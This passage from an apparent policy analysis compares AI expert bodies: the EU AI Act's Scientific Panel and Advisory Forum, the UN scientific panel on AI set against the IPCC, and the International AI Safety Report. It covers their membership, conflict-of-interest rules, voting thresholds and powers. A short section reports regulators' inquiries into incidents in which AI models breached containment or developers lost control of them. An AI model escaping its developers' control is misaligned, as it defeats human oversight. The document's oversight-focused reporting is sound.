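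They also thought the Commission would easily find excellent academics without conflicts, because it and the member states fund so many. That was optimistic, since public funding does not rule out company funding, and there are far fewer specialists in testing frontier models than AI professors. Their legal point is stronger, because a provider facing an expensive order has every reason to search the members' declarations for a ground of appeal.

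Zenner (2025), who advises a member of the European Parliament, took a more relaxed view in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. He noted that leading AI researchers often have research grants from companies, contracts to test the companies' models or some involvement in the companies' policy work. He thought this acceptable if enough members had no such ties and the group as a whole was impartial. Read strictly, the call would exclude anyone with a personal testing contract, regardless of who else was on the panel. It is less clear whether the rule would exclude an employee of a non-profit evaluator that has such a contract, since the company's agreement is with the organisation.

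### Rapporteurs and pay

The regulation does not provide for subgroups. For each task, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur to lead the work and two contributors. It consults the panel's chair and considers the members' expertise, availability, possible conflicts and any security concerns. Members can express interest in a task before the Commission chooses.

Teams of three are quicker to assemble than a standing subcommittee, and most members can avoid work outside their field. Such teams also leave more power with the Commission, which picks the people for each question. EFSA brings outsiders into its working groups, but the regulation does not mention doing so for these teams. Qualified applicants who do not get a seat go on a reserve list, but the list's stated purpose is to replace members who leave.

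Rapporteurs and contributors receive a fee when the AI Office has requested the task. Other members get their travel costs and sometimes subsistence. Members may prepare a warning on their own initiative at any time, but the regulation provides no fee for this. The panel's pay therefore rewards members for answering the Commission's questions but not for raising new ones. This may not matter to a well-paid researcher, but it could matter to a junior academic or an employee of a small non-profit, who would have to find the time elsewhere.

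### Votes on alerts and company information

The panel's most important power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office. The panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The required votes differ according to what members want to do:

| Action | Support needed | In a panel of 60 |
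|---|---|---|
| Ask the chair to arrange a hearing with stakeholders | Three members | 3 |
| Request information from a provider | One-third of members | 20 |
| Issue a qualified alert | Simple majority of members | 31 |

An alert needs the support of a majority of all members, not just of those who attend, so a vote of 25 to 15 in favour would fail. The panel's rules of procedure may allow decisions by silence, in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. This could make the threshold much easier to reach.

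After a vote in favour, the panel sends its reasons and evidence through a secure system. The European Commission gives the AI Office two weeks to process a complete alert. If the Office asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until that information arrives. The Office then decides whether to act. It can ask the provider for documents, evaluate the model or seek changes, but it must tell the AI Board before doing any of these. It can also close the alert without acting.

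A request for company information takes more steps. A rapporteur must make it with the authorisation of a third of the members, and show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request asks for no more than necessary. The AI Office has two weeks to weigh the request against the company's trade secrets. If the Office agrees, the Commission sends the request to the company, which can face a fine if it doesn't comply. This gives the panel considerably more power to get information than one that relies on goodwill, although the Commission controls whether the panel can use it.

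Only the rapporteur and contributors may then read the documents, for a limited time and after the rapporteur has explained how they will keep them confidential. If the documents revealed a danger, only three members would have seen the evidence, but the alert would need at least 31 votes. Even if all three voted in favour, at least 28 colleagues would have to rely on their description of it. That may work among scientists who trust one another, but it would be harder if the three disagreed, or if others suspected that one of them was too close to the company or too hostile to it.

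The rules also make it awkward for members to investigate on their own initiative. Only an appointed rapporteur can demand company documents, so a member preparing an alert without a request from the AI Office would either need the Commission to appoint a rapporteur first or have to build the case from public evidence.

The panel can also obtain company knowledge through hearings, by inviting a developer's engineers to explain a system without giving them a vote. EFSA's critics recommended a similar role for industry scientists. But the Commission publishes who took part and what the panel concluded, so companies are likely to save their more sensitive information for a confidential request.

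### Selecting the 60 members

The Commission opened the call on 16 June 2025, closed it on 14 September and announced the members on 1 June 2026. The process took 350 days, 260 of them after the deadline. The AI Office began to enforce the Act two months after the announcement, in August. If the next selection takes as long, the Commission will have to open the call in June 2027, about a year after the current members started, unless it renews their terms.

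Zenner reported that the call had attracted "hundreds of applicants", but the Commission gave no figure when it announced the appointments. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the number of applicants per seat or compare it with EFSA's. The panel filled all 60 places under a formal charter, but, as with EFSA, nobody can tell whether a less formal body would have attracted more applicants.

The official list, in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, gives each member's nationality. Counting each person once under the nationality shown produces these totals:

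| Nationality | Members |
|---|---|
| Seven EU countries with three members each (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden) | 21 |
| Six EU countries with two each | 12 |
| Fourteen EU countries with one each | 14 |
| Iceland and Norway | 2 |
| Other countries (two each from Canada, the UK and the US; one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine) | 11 |
| Total | 60 |

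The Commission appointed at least one expert from every EU and EEA country except Liechtenstein. The panel has 49 members from the EU and EEA, one more than the minimum. Before the appointments, Zenner had criticised the quotas, saying that member states had pressed the Commission to include them. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would have an expert ready for this work, and wanted the Commission to use its right to leave countries out.

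The quotas probably did less harm than he feared. One guaranteed member per country takes up 29 seats, and the Commission could fill the other 31 more freely, within the limit of three per country and the four-fifths rule. Nationality is also a loose constraint, because many Europeans work abroad. Of the three Italians, only Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome lives and works in Italy, according to Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI*. The others are at Oxford and Cambridge. One of the two Lithuanians, Mantas Mazeika, is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit (CAIS, 2026). A quota by place of work would have excluded these three expatriates from the European share, and might well have produced a weaker panel.

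Members' employers are harder to count than their nationalities because the official list leaves them out. Those details are in a separate file of biographies and declarations. According to the Commission, most members work in academia and the rest in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society, but its summary does not give the size of the academic majority.

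Employers' announcements and the Italian report place nine members. The count below takes the institution that announced the appointment, or the post that the report named, and ignores former jobs and membership of research networks:

| Type of institution | Members placed | Names |
|---|---|---|
| University | 5 | Abate (Oxford); Hernández-Orallo, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Pacchiardi (Cambridge); Quattrociocchi (Sapienza) |
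| Publicly funded research institute | 3 | Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Jin (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) |
| Non-profit research organisation | 1 | Mazeika (Center for AI Safety) |
| Not placed by this count | 51 | |

These nine are not a fair sample, since universities tend to announce such appointments. The list also includes founders of independent organisations that test AI models, such as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. Zenner had argued that the panel needed such people, with experience of finding models' dangerous capabilities while working outside the AI companies. He also wanted members in their twenties and thirties, because he thought earlier EU groups had relied too much on generalists who knew policy better than the technology.

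Limits on nationality do not prevent members from coming from the same institutions and networks. According to the University of Cambridge, three members belong to its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and two others used to. These five include the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Ten of the 60 members are affiliated with ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers. Such clusters are common in a small field and may help members work together, but people who trained or worked in the same places may also share assumptions about which risks matter most.

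Raja Chatila and Fredrik Heintz served on both the 2018 High-Level Expert Group and the Scientific Panel. Charlotte Stix, whose survey describes the earlier group, is also a panel member.

### The Advisory Forum

Under the AI Act, companies can sit on the Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the AI Board on the whole law. The European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* reports 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applications from companies, universities and civil society. Members serve for two years, renewable once, and elect their co-chairs. Five EU bodies and standards organisations also have permanent seats, including the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

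Unlike the panel, the Forum has thematic subgroups, so a company that makes medical software need not attend every discussion of general-purpose models. Participation is unpaid, according to ECTP, a construction research network that circulated the call. A large company can spare a member of its policy staff more easily than a small charity or start-up can, so the lack of pay probably tilts participation towards organisations that already have people in Brussels.

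The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), one of whose staff has a seat on the Advisory Forum, was unhappy with the balance of its membership. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), ECNL counted 36 members, or 21%, from organisations registered as non-profit. Academics hold some of the other seats, but civil society groups would easily lose a vote on which business was united. In July 2026 the Forum had not yet settled its voting rules or the composition of its working groups, and ECNL was waiting to see both.

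The selection of the Forum's members ended nine months after the call for applications closed. ECNL complained that the delay left civil society without an organised way to comment on important guidelines and on amendments to the AI Act in the first half of 2026. In an April 2026 letter, Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, civil society groups wrote that non-profits and many academic researchers have uncertain funding and cannot reserve money or staff for the work without a timetable. Delay may therefore reduce participation even among people who have already applied.

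The Forum meets at least twice a year and must publish an annual report (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Advisory Forum*, 2026). It held its first meeting on 19 June 2026, as FRA (2026) had announced, and its second on 16 November (European Commission, *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*). Because it has so many members and so few full meetings, it suits general problems such as standards and unclear guidance. Companies are unlikely to reveal a weakness in an unreleased model in front of competitors. The AI Office also has a more specialised taskforce for companies that have signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and this taskforce has discussed the code's chapter on safety and security.

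Compared with 2018, the main change is that companies and scientists no longer have to agree on one text:

| | High-Level Expert Group | Scientific Panel | Advisory Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Commission initiative | AI Act, Article 68 | AI Act, Article 67 |
| Duration | 2018 to 2020 | Standing, two-year terms | Standing, two-year terms |
| Members | 52 | 60 | 174, plus five permanent |
| Company employees as members | Yes | No, if the company is an AI provider | Yes |
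| Smaller units | Two working groups | Teams of up to three for each task | Thematic subgroups |
| Main job | Ethics guidelines and policy recommendations | Advice and warnings on general-purpose models | Advice on applying the whole Act |

If Metzinger were drafting red lines for the Scientific Panel today, no company employee could ask him to remove them. But the companies would still send their objections to the Commission, directly or through the Forum, and the Commission could decide in their favour.

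### The panel's work up to December 2026

The Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. Members also discussed whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the incidents as the first test of how the EU would enforce its AI rules.

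After the meeting, panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the Office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. Members thus helped to shape a legal demand within six months of their appointment. A panel recruited at the same pace after the incidents would have been formed too late to do so.

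These were the Office's own requests, so the panel did not need the support of 20 members. That was presumably faster, but under the regulation, the panel has a right to see a company's answers only when it has made a formal request. The members' influence on what happens next therefore depends on how much the Office chooses to share with them.

The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. The AI Office briefed members on its first enforcement actions and invited them to propose topics. Members then discussed the scope of their initial work in five areas: model evaluations; cyber risk; manipulation and social risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. In its account of the meeting two days later, the European Commission reported no formal opinion or qualified alert from the panel. This is unsurprising for a body less than six months old,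 but nobody yet knows whether 31 of its members can agree on a warning, or whether the AI Office would act on one.

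## The United Nations AI panel and the climate panel

Like the EU's Scientific Panel, the United Nations panel on AI has a charter and a continuing mandate, but it has no law to help enforce. Its 40 members review existing research and report to governments once a year. Its obvious model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN established in 1988 to review the science of climate change, its effects and the possible responses. The UN copied some of the IPCC's features for the AI panel and left out others, most importantly governments' right to approve the text of reports.

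### The panel's charter

A temporary advisory group convened by UN Secretary-General António Guterres in 2023 proposed the panel a year later. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, created it by consensus on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society.

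In its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly asks the panel to synthesise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in one report a year. The report should be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. The panel can add thematic briefs when it sees a need. It presents its report at the Dialogue, and its co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. The resolution does not entitle the panel to demand documents from a company or to test a model.

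The panel is not allowed to deal with military AI. This limit is hard to apply to frontier models, because a model that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon could also help an army. The panel's first report discusses misuse by non-state actors but leaves out chemical and biological risks where they concern the military.

Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General must hold an open call and recommend 40 people, and the General Assembly then appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The Secretary-General must look for outstanding expertise, a range of disciplines, and balance between regions and between men and women. He must also give "due consideration" to governments' nominees but need not choose them.

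The conflict-of-interest rules are almost entirely about disclosure. Candidates must declare all financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and members must keep declaring them, but no interest disqualifies anybody. The resolution does not mention recusal or a cooling-off period, and it does not require the UN to publish the declarations. An employee of an AI company can therefore join the UN panel while keeping the job, which the EU's rules forbid for its own panel.

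The panel may set up working groups as needed and consult outside experts informally. Its members elect two co-chairs, one of whom must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one, and may add up to three vice-chairs. The resolution says little else about how the panel should work. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The panel's leaders therefore had to work out the procedures themselves while producing a report.

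The panel's future is less secure than the UN's description of it as a standing body suggests. The General Assembly may decide during a review in its eighty-second session, which starts in September 2027, whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. Members will be just over halfway through their terms at that point. Guterres had to find staff support within the UN's existing resources, supplemented by voluntary donations, and the resolution has no provision for paying members.

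### From 2,600 applications to 40 members

The call for candidates ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, about 65 for each seat. EFSA had about eight per seat in 2023. The UN's terms evidently did not deter applicants, though its FAQ does not show how many met the criteria or whether anyone turned down a place. Applicants also could not have known how much work the panel would involve, because nobody had yet served on it.

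Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's education and culture agency UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. In *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, Guterres called this review independent. It was presumably independent of governments and companies, but not of the UN. Oweke writes that UN bodies with overlapping digital mandates compete for money and influence. Using three of them may at least have stopped any one from choosing its favourites.

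IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, dates the announcement of the proposed members to 4 February 2026. The General Assembly appointed them eight days later, 140 days after the call had opened. The European Commission took 350 days to fill its 60 seats. The UN was faster even though it had to put its list to a vote of the whole Assembly, so speed depends on more than how formal the process is.

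The United States asked for a recorded vote on 12 February, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, as UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and another 72 member states recorded no vote.

The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel cannot regulate anything, so that part of the objection seems aimed at what its reports might lead to. The lack of American support still matters because several of the most important frontier developers are based in the United States. American scientists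 can still take part, and two of the panel's members are American nationals.

Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of one member, Andrei Neznamov of Russia. Its representative said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a managing role at a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised a potential conflict of interest. The British representative urged the panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

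### Where the members work

The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives a two- or three-sentence biography of each person. The count below uses the first current post in each entry, except for Neznamov. His entry starts with a research institute, but he is also a managing director at Sberbank, the bank that Ukraine was worried about.

| Main employer | Members | Names or examples |
|---|---|---|
| University | 26 | Bengio (Montréal), Heidari (Carnegie Mellon), Nakatumba Nabende (Makerere) |
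| Company | 7 | Barral (Google DeepMind), Dramé (CoastGIS), Neznamov (Sberbank), Nickel (Meta), Orús (Multiverse Computing), Savarese (Salesforce), Tadesse (Microsoft) |
| Public research organisation | 3 | Lu (CSIRO, Australia), Teo (AI Singapore), Wang (Zhejiang Lab, China) |
| News organisation | 1 | Ressa (Rappler, Philippines) |
| Non-profit | 1 | Mateen (PATH) |
| No employer given | 2 | Coello Coello, Song |

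Universities employ about two-thirds of the members, but several members have ties to both universities and companies. Silvio Savarese is chief scientist of Salesforce and a professor at Stanford. Román Orús is a founder and the chief science officer of Multiverse Computing and a physics professor. Among the members in the university row, Tuka Alhanai is also a founding partner of an AI services firm, and Vukosi Marivate and Piotr Sankowski have each co-founded a company. Together with the seven company employees, this makes at least ten members, a quarter of the panel, with a past or present company role. Short biographies leave out most research grants and shareholdings, so the full extent of members' commercial ties is unknown.

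Company members do not necessarily bring knowledge of frontier models. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a big American technology firm, but Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs Microsoft's "AI for Good" lab in Kenya, and Joëlle Barral's work at Google DeepMind includes healthcare. Maximilian Nickel, who leads research at Meta on the alignment and governance of frontier AI, comes closest to being a specialist in frontier models. Nobody on the panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic. The panel has to cover agriculture, children's rights and the economy as well as frontier risks, so it needed more than model builders. The EU's panel has a much narrower task and could recruit more specialists in testing models.

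The nationality limit spread the seats over 37 countries, but the members' workplaces are less widely spread. Only two members sit on the panel as Americans, but eight hold posts at universities in the United States. Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two members, the limit for a single affiliation. Princeton's two are from Senegal and Latvia.

### Seven working groups and a first report

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and had to have a report ready for the Global Dialogue in early July. They elected Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. In its FAQ, the UN had promised an "inaugural annual report" by July. The members decided that they could not write a comprehensive report in four months and wrote a preliminary one instead.

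In the UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Bengio described how the panel divided its work. The whole panel chose seven themes: the science of AI, its uses in society, economic effects, security and the environment, human rights and democracy, individual and cultural flourishing (including child safety), and management and governance. Members ranked the groups working on these themes and picked the ones where they thought they could contribute most. A volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule but had no extra say over the content.

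Every member could read the drafts of all seven groups and attend their meetings. After a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, volunteers from each group formed a smaller editorial group to make urgent decisions. Most members had two or three meetings a week, and the panel held more than 60 online meetings. That is a lot of work for someone with a full-time university job. The next open call may get fewer applicants as people hear about the workload, or the pace may ease after the first report.

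These subgroups divided the writing but probably did not reduce the commitment much, because members also attended weekly meetings of the full panel. Someone who wanted to write a few pages on AI in agriculture still had to accept a three-year seat. The resolution lets the panel consult outsiders informally, and Bengio told the General Assembly that it might set up a more regular way to do so.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July. It warns that nobody can scientifically guarantee that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, will follow their instructions. It also discusses sexual deepfakes, chatbots' effects on mental health, AI's poor performance in most languages, and its beneficial uses in medicine. The panel says it cannot yet judge whether AI's savings on individual tasks will add up to faster economic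 growth, or how much AI increases the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic.

Members broadly agreed with the findings, but none had to endorse every point. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that Ressa told reporters the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus. Two weeks earlier, she had told the General Assembly that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because getting 40 scientists to agree pulls the text towards the centre. She also said that differences between nations had caused less trouble than she expected.

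The panel expects to follow the report with briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and whether governance rules work. Its next annual report is scheduled for the Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page. The United Nations (2026) calls the 2027 report the panel's first comprehensive report.

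### Arguments about independence

Governments disagreed about how independent of governments the panel should be. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a bigger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, but the resolution does not bar their employees from serving on it.

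Uruguay's representative, speaking only for Uruguay, praised the panel in the General Assembly as impartial. Oweke also thinks it has strengths, because it combines technical and social expertise and has more freedom than the IPCC to decide how to work. But he doubts whether it can fully protect itself from the companies that employ some of its members.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argue that the panel has asked the public to trust it without giving enough evidence. They object that the panel has not published its members' declarations of interests. It named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts, the conditions, or how much of the support was in kind. They stress that none of this shows a donor or company has captured the panel. Dignum sat on the advisory group that proposed the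 panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the idea.

The lack of published declarations would be the easiest of these problems to fix. Outsiders can see that one member works for Meta, but not whether a university member owns technology shares or runs a laboratory on company money. Tucker and colleagues point to the European Medicines Agency, which puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database. They also want a standing committee on conflicts, with rules on recusal, and pooled funding so that no government pays for a particular output. The panel says in its acknowledgements that it could not have done its job without its donors, so the terms of their support are worth knowing.

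Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, later reported in Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had funded OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties are less direct than a job at an AI company, which several members openly have, but they may be harder to spot because a biography seldom lists who paid for someone's research.

Tucker and colleagues also ask whether governments can filter the panel's reports. The record is clearer on this than they allow. The UN's FAQ states that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and the report states that members had full discretion over its content. Governments do, however, set the panel's schedule and can end the panel.

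The UN's own staff are a less obvious source of influence. Oweke writes that member states did not want to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, yet that office coordinates it. The report also names nine rapporteurs from UN bodies, including three from UNESCO and two from the ITU, but its acknowledgements do not specify their roles. Three United Nations University staff helped with drafting. They answered to the panel on the text and to the university only on administration. That arrangement is sensible, and the panel could extend it to the rapporteurs if the rapporteurs wrote any of the report.

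Tucker and colleagues think the report gives too much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risks compared with the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this mirrors the research interests of prominent members. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* goes further and argues that Bengio's warnings about existential risk are free advertising for the industry. Counting pages is unlikely to settle the disagreement over emphasis, because a risk that threatens everyone may deserve more space than a common but smaller harm. A better criticism is that the panel has not explained how it ranked its topics.

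The report also depends on other work by its co-chair. One of its main claims is that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" in which they must either act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. For this it cites the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads. Mila, the research institute he founded, says that several people from its community also helped create the UN report. The claim may still be right, but a government that reads both reports should not count them as two independent opinions.

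### How the climate panel works

The IPCC involves governments at the beginning and end of each report and leaves the work in between to scientists. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the IPCC recruits authors. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, submitting each expert's CV, relevant publications and field. A bureau of experts then selects authors by expertise while trying to balance regions, genders, institutions and disciplines.

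The authors join one of three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and how people can adapt, and ways to limit it. The groups meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by discussion instead of voting. Where the evidence is uncertain, they use standard phrases tied to numerical ranges of likelihood, so that "likely" means the same thing in every chapter. A report can set out competing interpretations. Outside experts review the drafts in several rounds.

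Governments help choose the IPCC's questions at the start and approve its summary for policymakers line by line at the end, though scientists remain responsible for the underlying assessment. Tucker and colleagues consider this approval a bigger threat to the IPCC's independence than its funding. Oweke says that approval has become more difficult as climate change has become more politicised. The advantage of the process is that governments cannot easily dismiss sentences they have approved.

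In 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national academies of science, to review the IPCC's whole process. The IPCC then adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which authors disclose their interests confidentially and a standing committee reviews them. This is a check that the UN's AI panel lacks, but the public still has to trust the committee because it can't see the disclosures.

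| | IPCC | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | Governments and observer organisations nominate | Open call, with nominations from governments |
| Choosing experts | Bureau selects authors | Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints |
| Working groups | Three | Seven |
| Time for a full report | Six to seven years | One year |
| Rules of procedure | All member governments decide | The panel decides |
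| Governments' control of the summary | Line-by-line approval | None |
| Conflicts of interest | Confidential disclosure, reviewed by a committee | Disclosure to the UN |

The IPCC does not pay its authors and asks them to work through a formal process that takes years, yet it has produced six major reports. This suggests that scientists do not always avoid permanent bodies and heavy procedure, although it does not show how many experts declined. Authors may serve for influence or prestige, since IPCC reports have fed into the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, and the panel shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize. They may also join because their government or university expects them to, or because they enjoy working with the best people in their field.

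A new AI panel does not have the same record. Bengio and Ressa are famous enough to attract colleagues, and the first report got worldwide attention, but scientists will eventually want to know whether governments used it. Most of the academics in Rimkutė and Haverland's survey of the Commission's expert groups believed that their advice had reached the proposal, but the UN panel's members cannot point to anything comparable yet.

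### What an AI panel could copy

The IPCC's timetable does not suit AI, because a report that took six years would describe systems that nobody still used. The UN panel cites an estimate that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows about three to eight times between annual reports. Over six years, it would grow more than a thousandfold even at the slower rate, if the trend lasted that long.

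Annual reports leave little time for checking, however. The UN panel expects to widen its consultation with outside experts only after its preliminary report, whereas the IPCC builds outside review into every report. Dropping such review entirely would be a mistake, because a panel of 40 will always have gaps in its expertise. The panel could give ten outside specialists three weeks to review a chapter, then publish their comments with its replies. Thematic briefs need even more care. Oweke notes that they get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, yet they will probably deal with the newest and least certain claims.

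To combine speed with review, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggests that each working group report twice a year and publish its work as a preliminary draft as soon as the group approves it. A central committee of experts would then comment on the draft before the final version, and would write the annual report from the groups' material. Governments would get early warning and know that the text might change, but journalists and ministers might treat every draft as final.

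The UN panel could easily copy the IPCC's standard language for uncertainty, as Tucker and colleagues ask. This would let it report a serious but disputed risk without overstating it or leaving it out. If Ressa is right that consensus kept the first report's warnings to a minimum, governments would also benefit from knowing what a large minority believed. The IPCC already attaches dissenting comments to its reports.

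Line-by-line approval is much less attractive. It would force the AI panel to negotiate its text every year with governments that include the United States, which opposes the panel's existence, and China, whose companies compete with American ones. Governments could instead suggest questions at the start and comment publicly on a draft, and the scientists could reject their comments. The panel would lose some of the political commitment that approval brings to the IPCC's summaries. But weak text that every government accepts is of little use when AI may have changed by the time they agree on it.

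Bommasani proposes that scientists start building consensus through NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, rather than through governments. The conference would run pilot exercises based on lessons from the IPCC. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, so it already brings together many of the scientists a panel would need to recruit. Bommasani wrote the proposal before the UN formed its panel, and later added that the panel's function was unclear and that remarks by President Trump at the UN might put the panel in jeopardy.

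NeurIPS would make it easier to involve company researchers, who already take part in the conference, but it would worsen conflicts of interest because the conference depends heavily on industry funding and has industry people in its leadership. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS can manage these conflicts much as it does when reviewing papers, but this seems too optimistic. A reviewer who has worked with an author can skip that paper, whereas a question such as whether governments should license frontier models affects every frontier developer. If all their employees withdrew, the exercise would lose many of the people who made the conference attractive.

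The biggest difference from climate science is that companies hold the internal test results for frontier AI and decide which to publish. The IPCC and the UN's AI panel both synthesise existing research, which works when most of the important measurements are available to outsiders. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* reports the panel's warning that safety tools often depend on the limited test data that companies disclose. The panel's reference list includes policies and technical reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because there is often no independent substitute.

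Tucker and colleagues think it inconsistent to criticise developers' self-assessment and then rely on evidence from developers or organisations close to them. They count as such evidence the estimate of how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling, which comes partly from METR, an organisation that tests models but does not build them. The panel could hardly ignore company evidence, because it would then have little to say about the newest systems. But it could mark which findings rest on a developer's own tests and which an outsider has reproduced, so that readers could discount the first kind as they saw fit.

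Putting company scientists on the panel only partly helps, because they often could not share unpublished results. The Oxford proposal would create a separate industry council and let each working group include up to three experts with industry ties. That would bring in more specialists without giving companies many seats on the main body, but it would not require companies to disclose anything.

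The UN panel's report calls for a continuing forum where frontier developers, governments and scientists can talk, and suggests that the UN could host it. The forum could arrange for panel members to read sensitive test results under agreed rules. But participation would be voluntary, and a developer with an embarrassing result would have the most reason to stay away. The EU's panel can ask the Commission to demand information under threat of a fine. The General Assembly has no such power over companies, so a government that wanted the UN panel to see these results would have to obtain them under its own laws and share them.

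## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a regular review of research on the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the 29 countries and the European Union represented there agreed to support a report on frontier AI that would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. The report is not based on a treaty or statute, whereas the EU's AI panel is based on a law and the UN's on a General Assembly resolution.

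The UK also picked the chair. Its science department commissioned Yoshua Bengio, who already sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board and had won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. The statement mentions no vote or competition. By contrast, the members of the UN's AI panel elected him co-chair in 2026.

### Who writes and who comments

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (February 2024), a short document, is the nearest thing to a charter. It gives the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. It does not require a public call for writers, and it sets no national quotas for them, no fixed terms and no rules on recusal. Reports should be open about contributors' interests, but the document does not bar anyone because of them.

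Most of these rules cover only the first report and are meant to be reviewed before any later one. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) web page still showed the same procedures in July 2025. Its change log records a new list of panel members but no new rules.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) name the contributors to the second edition, who form several layers:

| Layer | Size in 2026 | Who chooses them | Part in the text |
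|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | UK government | Final decision |
| Writers (2 lead writers, 3 chapter leads, 4 core writers, 24 others) | 33 | Chair | Draft and revise |
| Senior advisers | 24 | Chair | Advice and comments |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Technical comments |
| Reviewing organisations | 18 companies, 30 civil society bodies | Procedures do not specify | Comments on a full draft |
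| Informal reviewers | 71 | Procedures do not specify | Comments |

Publicity for the report tends not to distinguish between these groups. Thirty-three people wrote the 2026 edition, but PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* credits more than 100 experts as authors. That figure must include some reviewers, because the writers, the chair, the senior advisers, two planning advisers and the whole panel total only 92. The chair appoints the writers, but Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) describes all 96 experts on the first edition as nominees of governments and international organisations.

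The Expert Advisory Panel looks the most official of the layers but has little control over the text. The UK government's July 2025 membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* names 31 panel members. About 20 worked for governments, public agencies or international organisations, six for universities or research institutes, and two for companies. Canada nominated its chief science adviser and France its national coordinator for AI. Members can warn the writers if ministers are likely to misread a chapter, and their job includes promoting the findings at home. They cannot block any of the wording, whereas governments on the IPCC approve the summary line by line.

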